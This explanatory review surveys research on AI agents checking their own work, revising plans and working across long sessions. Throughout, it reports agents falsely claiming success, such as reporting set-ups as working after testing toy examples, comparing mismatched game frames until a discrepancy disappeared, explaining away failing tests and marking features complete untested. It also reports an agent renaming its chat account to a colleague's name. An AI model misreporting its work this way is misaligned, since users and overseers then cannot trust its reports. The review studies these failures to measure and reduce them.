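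*FeatureArc* (2026) found a similar effect in projects where agents add features in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the new feature passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time, but only 24.5% of the time if the previous stage had failed. In those stages the agent was building on defective code, and it did not notice the earlier errors in 94.9% of them. The agents' tests also seem to have been weaker than those in Luo and colleagues' study. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's last test had passed, and 47.9% when it had failed.

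The best models in Luo and colleagues' study were not the best at detecting their own errors.

| Model | First solution correct | Errors detected | Passes correct | Errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
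| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |

The top four models detected 49% to 58% of their errors, while the six Qwen models detected 63% to 72%. This is probably because strong models make fewer obvious mistakes, such as programs that do not run, so the errors left in their first solutions are harder to find.

Repair success, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy across the ten models. Some of this correlation follows from the definitions, because every repaired error adds a correct final solution. A model that lacks the skill for a task will also tend to fail at both the first attempt and the repair.

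The published rates also imply that strong models later fix many errors that their first checks miss. For every 100 tasks DeepSeek-V4-Flash attempted, about 41 first solutions were correct. The first round of checking exposed errors in another 29, and the agent repaired about 20 of those. That makes roughly 60 correct solutions, but 77 were correct at the end, so the agent must have fixed around 17 whose errors the first round had missed. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B implies almost no later fixes. The 51.52% therefore describes only the first round of checking, and a strong model's final sign-off is considerably more reliable.

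### Did the harness prompt the checking?

The Terminus 2 harness prompts the model to confirm that it has finished, so it might be responsible for some of the checks. Luo and colleagues argue that the harness is not the main cause. Its basic instructions do not include running tests or inspecting output, and the judges did not count the confirmation prompt, or a bare statement that the work looked correct, as a check. But they did count any test an agent ran because of the prompt, and Luo and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

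The standard for a check was also low. Listing a folder to see whether the output file existed counted as a check, and the check passed if the file was there. The 99.53% therefore shows that agents look at what they have made, but not that they test it well.

Stricter definitions give lower and more varied rates. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) recorded whether agents in a different harness ran an end-to-end demonstration of the finished program. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%, and Gemini Flash in none. Most of these models are older than the ones Luo and colleagues tested, and an agent that skipped the demonstration may still have compiled its code.

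Agents check faulty work about as often as they check correct work. In Turing's 3,600 trials on hard Terminal-Bench 3 tasks, which Park (2026) describes in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, agents ran a validation command in 76.4% of the trials that passed and 76.8% of those that failed. They also claimed success slightly more often when they had failed (84.3%) than when they had passed (80.6%). Turing has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells training data meant to address such failures, but its result agrees with work on other tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) sampled 300 faulty submissions that it calls silent misses, and the agent had run tests in 99.7% of them.

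This suggests that Kimi K3's 35 false claims to have verified every requirement on Terminal-Bench 4 more likely came from weak checks than from skipped ones. It also limits what developers can expect from simply telling an agent to test its work.

### Testing the wrong thing

It is easier to see how checks miss faults on tasks where the right test is fairly clear. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 51 such tasks, each requiring them to get the software from a published research paper running on a new cloud machine. A hidden test then ran a shortened version of one of the paper's experiments. Five models in the OpenHands harness solved between 7.8% and 51.0% of the tasks.

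Of the 255 runs, 181 failed. In 102 of those failures, the agent ended the run itself instead of running out of time or steps. Each agent also had to write a file summarizing the set-up. In the files from these 102 runs, agents reported success in 60 and partial success in 32.

Only 74 runs passed the hidden test, and 60 others falsely reported success. Even if all 74 had reported success, only 55% of such reports would have been correct. Reports of partial success were much more reliable. Of the 33 runs that the agent ended with one, 32 had failed.

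One task used AdaLoRA, a method for adapting a language model by training a small number of additional weights. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the paper's code library and wrote a test that used a toy model. The test passed, and the agent reported success. The hidden test ran a small version of the paper's experiment, training a real language model for three steps. It crashed because it required a missing software package that the toy model didn't use.

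Wang and colleagues call this self-validation drift. It occurred in all 32 failed runs that GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended themselves. In each, the agent ran something substantial, such as a program from the paper's code, and reported success. But it had tested the wrong target, set an easier condition than the hidden test, or missed a requirement specific to the task.

The other 28 false reports of success came from GPT-5.4-Mini and Grok-4.20. In 16 of the 70 failed runs that these two models themselves ended, they did no more than import a library, print a help message, run a toy example or write the summary. The published counts do not show how many of those 16 runs were reported as successes.

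The instructions may have contributed. They were to set up the software, "run a simple test" and write the summary. A toy example is a simple test, so the agent in the AdaLoRA run arguably followed them. Naming the experiment that had to work might have prevented some of the drift, but Wang and colleagues did not try this.

Agents in DeployBench also reported some partial work honestly. GPT-5.4-Mini tried to build a data-storage system from 2011 whose code no longer compiled. It fixed the easy parts, then stopped and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex got the same system working by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files. GPT-5.4-Mini may have lacked the skill to do that. But its failed runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average, versus 10.2 for its successful ones, which suggests that it sometimes gave up early.

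Park's more general explanation for weak checks is that the agent derives both the solution and the check from the same reading of the task. If that reading is wrong, a faulty solution can pass a faulty check. In Turing's data, 38.4% of failures came from misreading the problem, 28.8% from leaving out a stated requirement, and 22.1% from missing a numerical threshold.

One agent built a database that kept copies of its data on several machines. Deleted items had to stay deleted even if one machine had missed the deletion. The agent reported that all 14 of its tests had passed five times in a row, but no test involved a machine that had missed a deletion. Another agent had to show that a program gave the same output whatever order its parts ran in. It ran the program 100 times and got identical results, but it assigned the work the same way each time. In a forecasting task, an agent confirmed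 that its file had 2,400 rows, no gaps and sensible values, but it didn't calculate the forecast error, which the task required to be within a set limit.

The agent may also test the right quantity but allow too much error. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simulation of how a solid structure moves under load. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test that allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a program that predicted no movement would have passed. The submitted program passed this test but failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

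A gap in an agent's tests can be dangerous even when its work is correct. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), researchers planted a security fault in a program that an agent had built correctly. The program still passed all of the agent's own tests, but a separate verifier caught the fault.

If an agent's mistake starts with a misreading, asking it about possible problems before it begins may help more than asking it to review its work afterwards. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5 on data-preparation tasks containing hidden traps, such as unconverted units. When they made the model plan, run, verify and resolve problems in separate steps, the share of relevant traps it warned about rose from 74% to 90%, and its average score rose by about a quarter. They attribute most of the score gain to the planning step, in which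 the model was asked about hazards in advance, and to sturdier handling of the final submission. Having the model criticize its own work and try again contributed only about 6% of the gain.

### Discrepancies explained away

Agents sometimes notice a problem while checking their work but dismiss it. *Finding the Right Fit* found that Kimi K3 did this in 3 of its 35 runs with false reports. The model attributed what it saw to a fault in its own test program in one run, a problem it believed it had already fixed in another, and existing behaviour in someone else's code in the third. Each discrepancy matched a test that the work later failed in grading.

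In at least 43 of the 300 faulty submissions in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the agent's own test results already included one of the failures the grader later found, and the agent still described that test as failing the last time it mentioned it. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results. The problem may also be more common elsewhere. *FeatureArc* found that agents usually dismissed failures of their own tests.

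Kimi K3's attempt at the game console shows how an agent can remove a discrepancy without removing its cause. The agent had no reference picture, so it wrote its own software model of the console and compared the model's output with the design's. It made real repairs that reduced the number of mismatched pixels more than a hundredfold. To remove the rest, it compared frame 60 of the model with frame 40 of the design. The two matched exactly, and the agent took this as proof that the picture was correct.

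The harness, openJiuwen, then prompted the agent to check every requirement again. The agent repeated the same comparison for seven more turns and reached the same conclusion, but the grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong. In a different harness, the same model removed the remaining defect and passed every test. openJiuwen sent this prompt on 54 of Kimi K3's 63 tasks. The prompt did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that the researchers read closely, but they read only a few, so it may have helped in other runs.

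Whether a model can fix a mistake also depends on whether the harness lets it see that something went wrong. In a task that involved moving text in an image, Kimi K3 started an image editor in a way that left the editor waiting indefinitely for input. One harness, PI, set no default time limit on commands, so the run sat idle until the 40-minute deadline. Another harness, openJiuwen, stopped the command after five minutes and reported a timeout. The model then identified the mistake, confirmed that the finished image was already there, and passed the task. The PI run alone might suggest that the model can't recover from such an error.

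### Learning to repair one's own mistakes

Luo and colleagues also tried to train weaker models to check and repair their work. In the usual method, distillation, a weak student model learns to imitate complete runs by a stronger teacher model. But in those runs the teacher checks its own solutions, and the student will make different mistakes.

The researchers let the student work until it had its first complete solution, then gave the teacher, GLM-5.2, the same history and container. They added a temporary instruction for the teacher to work out what the task required, run checks that could distinguish success from failure, repair any defects and check again, without taking the expected answer from the program it was testing. They kept only the runs that passed the hidden tests, deleted the instruction, and trained the student to reproduce the teacher's part of each run, with the student's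 own part supplied as context.

For comparison, they trained the same students on complete runs by the teacher. Both methods used the same tasks and about 7,500 examples per student. The table gives the share of tasks solved on Terminal-Bench and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software and was not part of the training.

| Student | Terminal-Bench: untrained | Whole runs | Takeover | SWE-bench: untrained | Whole runs | Takeover |
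|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

The takeover method beat copying whole runs by 4.5 to 8.6 points on Terminal-Bench and by more on SWE-bench. On SWE-bench, copying whole runs made all three students worse, while the takeover method improved two and lowered the smallest one's score by about two points.

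Better checking and repair account for only part of the gain. Averaged over the three students, the takeover method raised the accuracy of first solutions by 5.5 points, although the training covered only what came after them. The improvement from first solution to last grew by 7.2 points, but that figure doesn't separate detection from repair. Repair seems more likely to have improved, because the teacher repaired 76% of the errors it detected, while the untrained students repaired 24% to 33%, and the teacher's detection rate without the special instruction was lower than theirs.

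Another experiment tested whether it mattered that the student made the first attempt. Qwen3.5-9B solved 33.3% of tasks when it learned from takeovers of its own attempts, around 31.5% when the attempts came from two other Qwen models, and 29.2% when they came from the teacher. This order fits the explanation, but scores varied by up to five points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

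Despite the extra checking, the students processed about the same number of tokens in total, or fewer, on tasks that they solved both before and after training. After training, they wrote 2.6 to 4.1 times as much text but took fewer turns, and each turn requires the model to reread the history.

### Robots that must judge their own success

Chen and colleagues' VIGIL benchmark, set in simulated homes, scores an agent's work and its closing report separately. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9% of episodes and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%, while InternVL3.5-38B ended 66.1% of episodes without reporting. Correct reports came, on average, within one or two steps of reaching the goal. Depending on the model, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress towards the goal. Either the agent badly misjudged the scene or it used the report to end the episode,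 and the benchmark's scores cannot show which.

Some tasks only required the agent to find an object and report its state, such as whether a lamp was on. GPT-5.4 left the house in the required state in 92.8% of these episodes but gave the correct report in only 72.0%. Mistakes in handling objects cannot explain the gap, because the agent did not have to move anything.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents would report better if they had less trouble acting. They told the agent when an object was out of reach or its path was blocked, but not whether it had achieved the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of reaching the goal rose by 13.9 percentage points, and its rate of both reaching the goal and reporting it correctly rose by 13.0 points. Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but its correct ones rose by less than one, and more of its episodes ended without a report. For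 some models, making the task easier does not fix their judgment of whether they have reached the goal.

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CodeActionBench*, tested newer models on 25 tasks with a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking bowls or hanging up a mug. The agent wrote code to move the arms and received camera images, contact readings and the results of its movements. When it stopped, it stated whether it had succeeded, and a hidden test examined what had physically happened. Each combination of model and harness made 75 attempts. These are the results for the three best:

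| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Successes that the agent claimed | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| Failed attempts | 20 | 38 | 41 |
| Failures that the agent admitted | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Failures that the agent called successes | 3 | 13 | 11 |
| Failures with no claim | 3 | 11 | 18 |

All the attempts without a claim in this table hit a limit on tool calls or simulated time, so we can't use them to assess the agent's judgment. Excluding them matters even more for the weaker models. Across all nine combinations, 345 of 491 failed attempts ended without a claim. In the other 146, the agent wrongly claimed success 74 times, or about half the time. Including all 491 failures would lower that rate to 15% and make the agents look far better at recognizing failure than they were.

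Astra's claims of success were correct in 54 of 57 cases, compared with 36 of 49 for Opus 5 in the benchmark's own harness. Part of this gap exists because Astra succeeded more often, but its claims were also more informative. It claimed success in 98% of its successful attempts and 15% of its failed ones, so a claim multiplied the odds of success by about 6.5. For Opus 5, the rates were 97% and 34%, and a claim multiplied the odds by 2.8. The harness may explain some of the difference, since Lyu and colleagues tested Astra only in Codex.

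## Experiments on whether agents revise their plans

When a check exposes a problem, an agent has to decide whether to repair its current approach or replace it. KRAFTON AI claimed that models plan well at the start but revise badly later. Researchers have tested this claim less thoroughly than false completion. They have found that agents often drift away from plans they wrote themselves, so the results do not show agents simply sticking to their plans. But agents may keep acting for a long time on a mistaken belief behind the plan.

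### Two opposite errors

An agent can keep a plan that new information has undermined, as in the example of the shared helper, or it can drop or distort a sound one. To choose between two plans, it should estimate how much work it would take to finish under each, including the work of switching, and pick the one that needs less. Work it has already done should count only if it reduces the work that remains.

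Suppose a plan takes ten steps and has a 20% chance of success, and the agent learns only at the end whether it worked. If each retry is independent, the agent needs five attempts on average, or 50 steps. Another plan takes fifteen steps and has an 80% chance of success, so it needs 15/0.8, or about 19 steps on average. The agent should switch, whether it has already taken five steps on the first plan or 500.

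If the agent is eight steps into an attempt at the first plan, it has two steps left and an 80% chance of having to start over, so succeeding with that plan would take an average of 2 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 more steps. Switching is still better. But if the first plan had an 80% chance of success, it would take an average of only 2 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 4.5 more steps, and switching would be a mistake.

Assuming that retries are independent overstates the chance that a retry will succeed, because an agent that repeats a command usually gets the same result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan can never work, and otherwise each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. The first attempt again has a 20% chance of success, but this falls to 15% after one failure and about 11% after two, so each failure strengthens the case for switching plans.

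### Do agents follow their own plans?

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work with ReAct, a common agent loop in which the model reasons before each action. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the model to follow it. A program then compared the plan with the log and counted it as followed if every checkable step matched an action in the declared order, even if the model took other actions in between.

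According to the paper's summary, models kept their plans in 22–45% of runs on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text simulation), Mind2Web (web tasks) and SWE-bench Verified. The full results vary more. Gemma-4-26B kept its plan in only 12% of runs on SWE-bench, and on a fourth benchmark, WebArena, the models kept their plans in 42% to 68% of runs.

Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, the average share of plans followed across models fell from 41% for plans of four or five steps to 12% for plans of six or seven. Some drop is expected because a plan counts as followed only if the agent completes every step, but if agents were equally likely to skip each step, the share would have fallen only to about 27%. The measure is also noisy. On a sample of 100 runs, the scoring program agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other hardly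 any better.

Oota and colleagues also built four programs that each make the model follow a particular type of plan. The first holds the model to a fixed plan. The second lets it revise the remaining steps after each one. The third divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. The fourth, called search, carries out several complete plans and keeps the run that a judge model selects. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two of the benchmarks.

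| | Plan in prompt only | Fixed plan | Revised plan | Subgoals | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, ALFWorld | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.6, ALFWorld | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 71.4% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4, ALFWorld | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 60.0% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4, SWE-bench | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.6, SWE-bench | 22.3% | 30.3% | 23.9% | 33.0% | 29.6% |
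| Gemma-4, SWE-bench | 12.6% | 24.7% | 17.0% | 29.0% | 21.1% |

The paper's main result is that DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld rose from 0.48 to 0.92, which the paper attributes to carrying out plans with a matching program. But the 0.92 comes from search, which gets several attempts at the task. The model scored only 0.56 when held to one fixed plan, and 0.72 when it chose the type of plan itself. Extra attempts don't explain all of search's advantage, since search still beat three ReAct runs with the same judge by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld.

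The most useful comparison here is between fixed and revised plans. Revising helped all three models on ALFWorld, by 3.5 to 11.2 points. On SWE-bench, it helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly but lowered the other two models' scores by 6.4 and 7.7 points. Revising did better in seven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The two programs differ in other ways, such as the length of their plans, so revision may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the results give little reason to think that more revision always helps. Following a plan more closely does not always help either, since holding DeepSeek-V4 to a fixed plan on WebArena lowered its success from 47% to 37%.

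These results, and the earlier finding that coding agents skipped 27.7% of their planned steps, count against at least the simplest form of the claim that agents are too rigid. But an agent that departs from its plan has not necessarily revised it well. The program that checked the logs could not tell whether an agent had dropped a step because the step was no longer needed or because the agent had lost track. An agent can also ignore its written steps while still acting on the wrong assumption that produced them.

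The other half of KRAFTON AI's claim, that models' first plans are good, is also doubtful for complex tasks. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models from 2025 could look up travel information and write detailed itineraries. Nothing changed during the task, yet the best model, GPT-5.2, got everything right in only 35% of cases.

### Replanning on live websites

Another way to study revision is to let an agent fail and then ask it for a new plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) did this with 104 tasks on live websites, mostly using GPT-5 nano, a small model. The agent wrote a list of subgoals and tried to carry them out. If it kept failing at one, it got a single chance to replan, either from the last subgoal it had completed or from scratch.

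The agent wrote its plans in ordinary English or in PDDL, a formal planning language in which each step has explicit preconditions and effects. The researchers compared both kinds with plans based on human experts' annotations.

| | English, before | English, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps split into smaller ones | 29.5% | 33.8% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
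| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Agent's steps with no human counterpart | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

After replanning, both kinds of plan matched the human plans less closely. The English plans became more detailed and gained extra steps, while the PDDL plans omitted more steps. The agent may have already completed some of the omitted steps, since it could replan from the last subgoal that worked.

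Yet the agent completed more subgoals and more whole tasks after replanning. Aghzal and colleagues think this is because it had explored the site by then and could write steps that suited the site. For example, a human plan may say to add the highest-rated activity to a wish list. A plan to find the card with the highest rating, open it and click the save control matches the human plan less closely, but it may be easier to carry out. When the agent split a subgoal it could not execute into smaller steps in English, those steps were executable in 68% of cases.

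Similarity to a human plan is therefore a poor test of whether a revision was good. The rise in completed subgoals is not conclusive either, because the agent got a second try at the task, smaller subgoals are easier to complete, and GPT-5 nano also judged the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained very little from replanning.

Even with the human plans, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, and about a third of its actions had no effect on the page, so planning was not the main obstacle.

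### Locally attractive moves and FLARE

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that agents go wrong before there is anything to revise. On their account, a model that reasons step by step gives each action *a* a score *û(s, a)* for how good it looks in the current situation *s*, then takes the highest-scoring one. If the score ignores later consequences, the model will choose actions that look good now but don't help it reach its goal.

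They prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. Whenever the score ranks action *a* above action *b*, there is a possible environment in which everything after *a* earns nothing, while some path after *b* earns *M*. The model picks *a* and gets zero, however large *M* is. Keeping several candidate paths does not solve the problem if the same scores determine which ones to discard. Looking one step ahead is enough in some environments where every policy of this kind fails.

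The proof shows that step-by-step choice comes with no guarantee. Real models may not choose this badly, because their preferences may already reflect later consequences. Choosing the action with the highest score would be optimal if *û(s, a)* equalled the best total reward available after *a*.

The argument depends on how models behave in practice, which Wang, Wu and colleagues tested mainly on questions that require following links through a database of facts. They included traps that looked attractive but led away from the answer. Models choosing step by step took the trap on the first move 55.6% of the time, and they recovered from a first error in 5.4% of cases.

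Their remedy, FLARE, works as follows:

1. From the current situation, it simulates short futures, three steps deep by default. It picks actions to explore by maximising *Q* + *c*√(log *N(s)* / (*N(s, a)* + 1)). *Q* is the action's value in the simulations so far, *N* counts visits, and *c* sets how strongly to favour less-explored actions.
2. A language model compares the simulated futures and scores them.
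3. FLARE passes the scores back to the actions that led to each future.
4. The agent takes only the best first action, then starts again from the new situation.

FLARE cut the rate of falling for traps to 17.8% and raised the rate of recovery after a first error to 29.7%. Average accuracy on the three question sets rose by 11 to 12 points. On ALFWorld, ReAct with FLARE succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for ReAct alone.

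But a model trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4% on ALFWorld without FLARE's explicit search. Training can apparently teach a model much of the foresight it needs, which weakens the case that agents need a separate planning procedure.

Reassessing after every action takes a lot more computation and improved success only modestly in one comparison. FLARE, which reassesses this often, succeeded in 77.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 73.5% for a similar search that committed to its whole chosen sequence of actions.

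FLARE is also better at avoiding early mistakes than at undoing them, since it still failed to recover about 70% of the time. It needs a way to simulate actions before taking them, which is difficult for actions such as emailing a customer. Most of its remaining failures came from looping, stopping before a solution or exploring too little. Nothing changed during these tasks, so they do not show how an agent responds to new information that undermines its plan.

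### Changing the goal

*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest test of how agents handle a goal that changes mid-run. It contains 181 web tasks in which a simulated user adds or replaces requirements. The user might ask for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston, then rule out overnight flights, then allow them if daytime flights cost over $150 more. Each change arrives when the agent reaches a stage that any successful run must pass, such as seeing the search results. If changes arrived after a fixed number of steps, different agents would be at different points in the task.

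Five recent models met 60% to 74% of the requirements on average and fully completed 28% to 43% of the tasks. Those scores could reflect the difficulty of the tasks themselves, so the researchers also gave the models 30 of the tasks with every requirement stated at the start. Of the 150 pairs of runs, 32% had a higher score when the requirements arrived gradually, 28% had a lower score and 40% had the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with gradual requirements, while GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen3.8-Flash did better.

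So agents did not generally do worse when they learned requirements late. However, this comparison covered only added requirements. Replaced requirements matter most here because they are more likely to invalidate a plan, but the evidence on them is the weakest.

Agents reacted appropriately right after a change about two-thirds of the time, but they did not always go on to meet the changed requirements. GPT-6.1 Sol eventually met 59% of those requirements when it had reacted appropriately and 47% when it had not. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 72% and 70%. In one run, an agent correctly worked out that a cheaper option had become acceptable, then chose a more expensive one.

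The researchers also tried six ways of handling a change, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a subset of the tasks.

| When the goal changed, the agent... | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| continued with the messages as they came | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| continued, with the current goal restated as one instruction | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| lost its history but kept the browser open | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| lost its history, kept the browser, and got the restated goal | 0.663 | 52.8 |
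| lost its history and started with a fresh browser | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| did the same and got the restated goal | 0.525 | 61.5 |

Starting again did more harm than good, because the agent had to repeat work that was still useful. Restating the goal while keeping that work gave the best score and took the fewest steps. The model that acted as the agent also judged the results, so the gain may not hold with other models or judges.

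### Changing the code

*Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test of a mid-run change to the environment. While an agent was fixing a software bug, a simulated user edited the same code, usually changing about seven lines in one file. The edit looked plausible but conflicted with the task. The researchers checked that a known correct fix passed the tests on its own but failed when combined with the edit. The edit came with a message such as "I tested this change locally. Please keep it as written."

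Across nine models and 200 tasks, the edit lowered the average bug-fix rate by 7.7 points. The drop was 1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 for GPT-5.5, but 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B.

Two controls make this result convincing. In the first, an edit compatible with the task changed the average score across seven models by only 0.1 points, so interruption alone was not the problem. The second, run on four of the models, separated the edit from the message. The message alone had no consistent effect, while an edit without the message lowered every model's score by 1.0 to 9.5 points, so the agents were not failing just because the user had asked them to keep the code.

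The researchers then examined runs that failed on bugs the same model could fix without interference. In 63.3% of them, the conflicting code was still active at the end. Opus 4.8 left the conflicting code in place in only 17.2% of its failures but replaced it with a wrong fix in 37.9%, so noticing that the situation has changed is evidently only part of the difficulty.

An agent that leaves the edit in place could be making either of the two errors, since it has failed to update its understanding of the code and has let a bad change spoil a correct fix. In real work, it could also tell the user about the conflict and ask what to do, but it would still fail these tests if it kept the edit.

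The strongest models' scores were less stable on longer tasks. On the DeepSWE benchmark, Opus 4.8 dropped 10 percentage points and GPT-5.5 dropped 8, but each model ran 25 tasks twice, so these drops represent only five and four of 50 runs. Neither model's score changed on SWE-Bench Pro, which also has long tasks.

*STT-Arena* (2026) describes similar failures in simulated worlds that change during a task. One agent keeps retrying a route after it becomes blocked. Another mistakes a regulatory restriction for a technical fault and tries the wrong remedy. These cases illustrate the first error well but do not show how common it is.

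### New actions, old beliefs

An agent may change its next action without revising its understanding of the situation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

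They also had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 of them (72%), evidence contradicting the agents' mistake appeared in the record before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in 7 of these runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

In 34 of the 95 runs, the agents responded to a problem, usually by replanning or retrying. None of these responses fully removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agents returned to the same loop through different actions.

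This supports a narrower version of KRAFTON AI's claim, in which agents readily change their actions but seldom re-examine their assumptions. It also fits Oota and colleagues' finding that agents often depart from their written plans. But the sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how rarely agents correct an error and go on to succeed. No human has checked the annotations for agreement.

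To measure revision properly, researchers would have to introduce the same fault into many runs, including ones that go on to succeed. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes such a design for broken tools. It separately records whether the agent noticed the fault, changed its next action, and reached the result it would have reached without the fault.

### Scheduled reviews and fixed criteria

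One remedy is to make the agent review its plan at set intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. Suppose a review takes as much work as *r* steps, and each step carries a probability *q* that something undermines the plan. Reviewing every *k* steps adds an average of *r/k* steps' worth of work per step. An undermined plan runs for about *k*/2 steps before the next review, which wastes an average of *qk*/2 steps' worth of work per step. The total of extra and wasted work is lowest when *k* = √(2*r*/*q*). If a review takes as much work as two steps and *q* is 1%, the agent should review its plan every 20 steps.

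Reviews can also cause the second error. If each one has a 4% chance of discarding a sound plan and wasting 50 steps, a review uses four steps on average instead of two, and the best interval between reviews rises to about 28 steps. Reassessing after every action, as FLARE does, makes sense only where reviews use few steps or mistakes are very serious.

The calculation assumes that the review will find the problem, but the 95 failed runs make that doubtful. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) distinguishes replanning, in which the agent reconsiders using information it already has, from a refresh, in which the harness queries the environment again. The agent waiting for Alex Turner could have replanned many times while still believing it had asked the right person. Reopening the sent message would have given it a chance to see the mistake. Loop detection in the harness can trigger a review,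 but the agent still has to question the right assumption.

The other remedy is to write down acceptance criteria for the finished work at the start and keep them fixed while the plan changes. For the forty test files, the criteria might be that all forty run under the new framework, that every test can still fail, and that everything will work after the next release. When the agent learns that the helper will be removed, it can see that its current plan will miss the third criterion. It can then change its method, but it can't reduce the job to thirty-one files.

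Fixed criteria would also guard against a model improving its completion rate by writing easier subgoals, as it could in the web-agent study. Kimi K3 did something similar with the game console when it compared different frames until two matched.

The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that a task contract fixed at the start could have addressed the error in 67% of their failed runs, but they did not rerun any of them with such a contract. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that restating the goal helped one model, but their restatement combined the user's changes into a single instruction instead of keeping the original criteria fixed.

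The agent may also misread the request and write the wrong criteria. Locking them would then preserve the mistake, so the user should approve them first. The user must be able to change them later. If the user decides that an overnight flight is acceptable after all, for example, the agent should record the new criteria before it replans.

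## Anthropic's harnesses for coding over many hours

Anthropic has built two harnesses that require agents to meet written criteria for finished work. In the first, from November 2025, each session builds one feature from a fixed list. The second, from March 2026, adds a separate evaluator that tries out the program and can send it back for repair. In Anthropic's main demonstration, the second harness produced a game-making program with a playable game, while a single agent produced one whose game did not respond to the keyboard. But the harness cost 22 times as much, and the comparison used only one run of each.

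### A list of features, all marked as failing

An agent that builds a large program may fill its context window many times. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to a project staffed by engineers who work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift. Compaction should in principle let the work continue, but Claude Opus 4.5 falls short of a production-quality result when it works in a loop with only a short request, such as to build a copy of Anthropic's chat website.

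The agent tended to attempt everything at once. It would run out of context halfway through a feature, and the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened and get the program running again. This happened even with compaction. Later in a project, an agent would see that earlier sessions had made progress and declare the job done. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them fully. They might test small pieces of code or send a request to the server, but miss that the feature did not work for someone using the website.

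Anthropic's remedy starts with an agent called the initializer, which runs the first session and differs from later agents only in its first prompt. It expands the user's request into a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website. Each entry has a description, steps for testing the feature, and a field called `passes`, which starts as false. The steps for the "new chat" button include clicking it and checking that a new conversation appears in the sidebar. The initializer also writes a script that starts the server, creates a file for progress notes, and saves an initial version of the code in Git, which stores each version so that later agents can undo a bad change.

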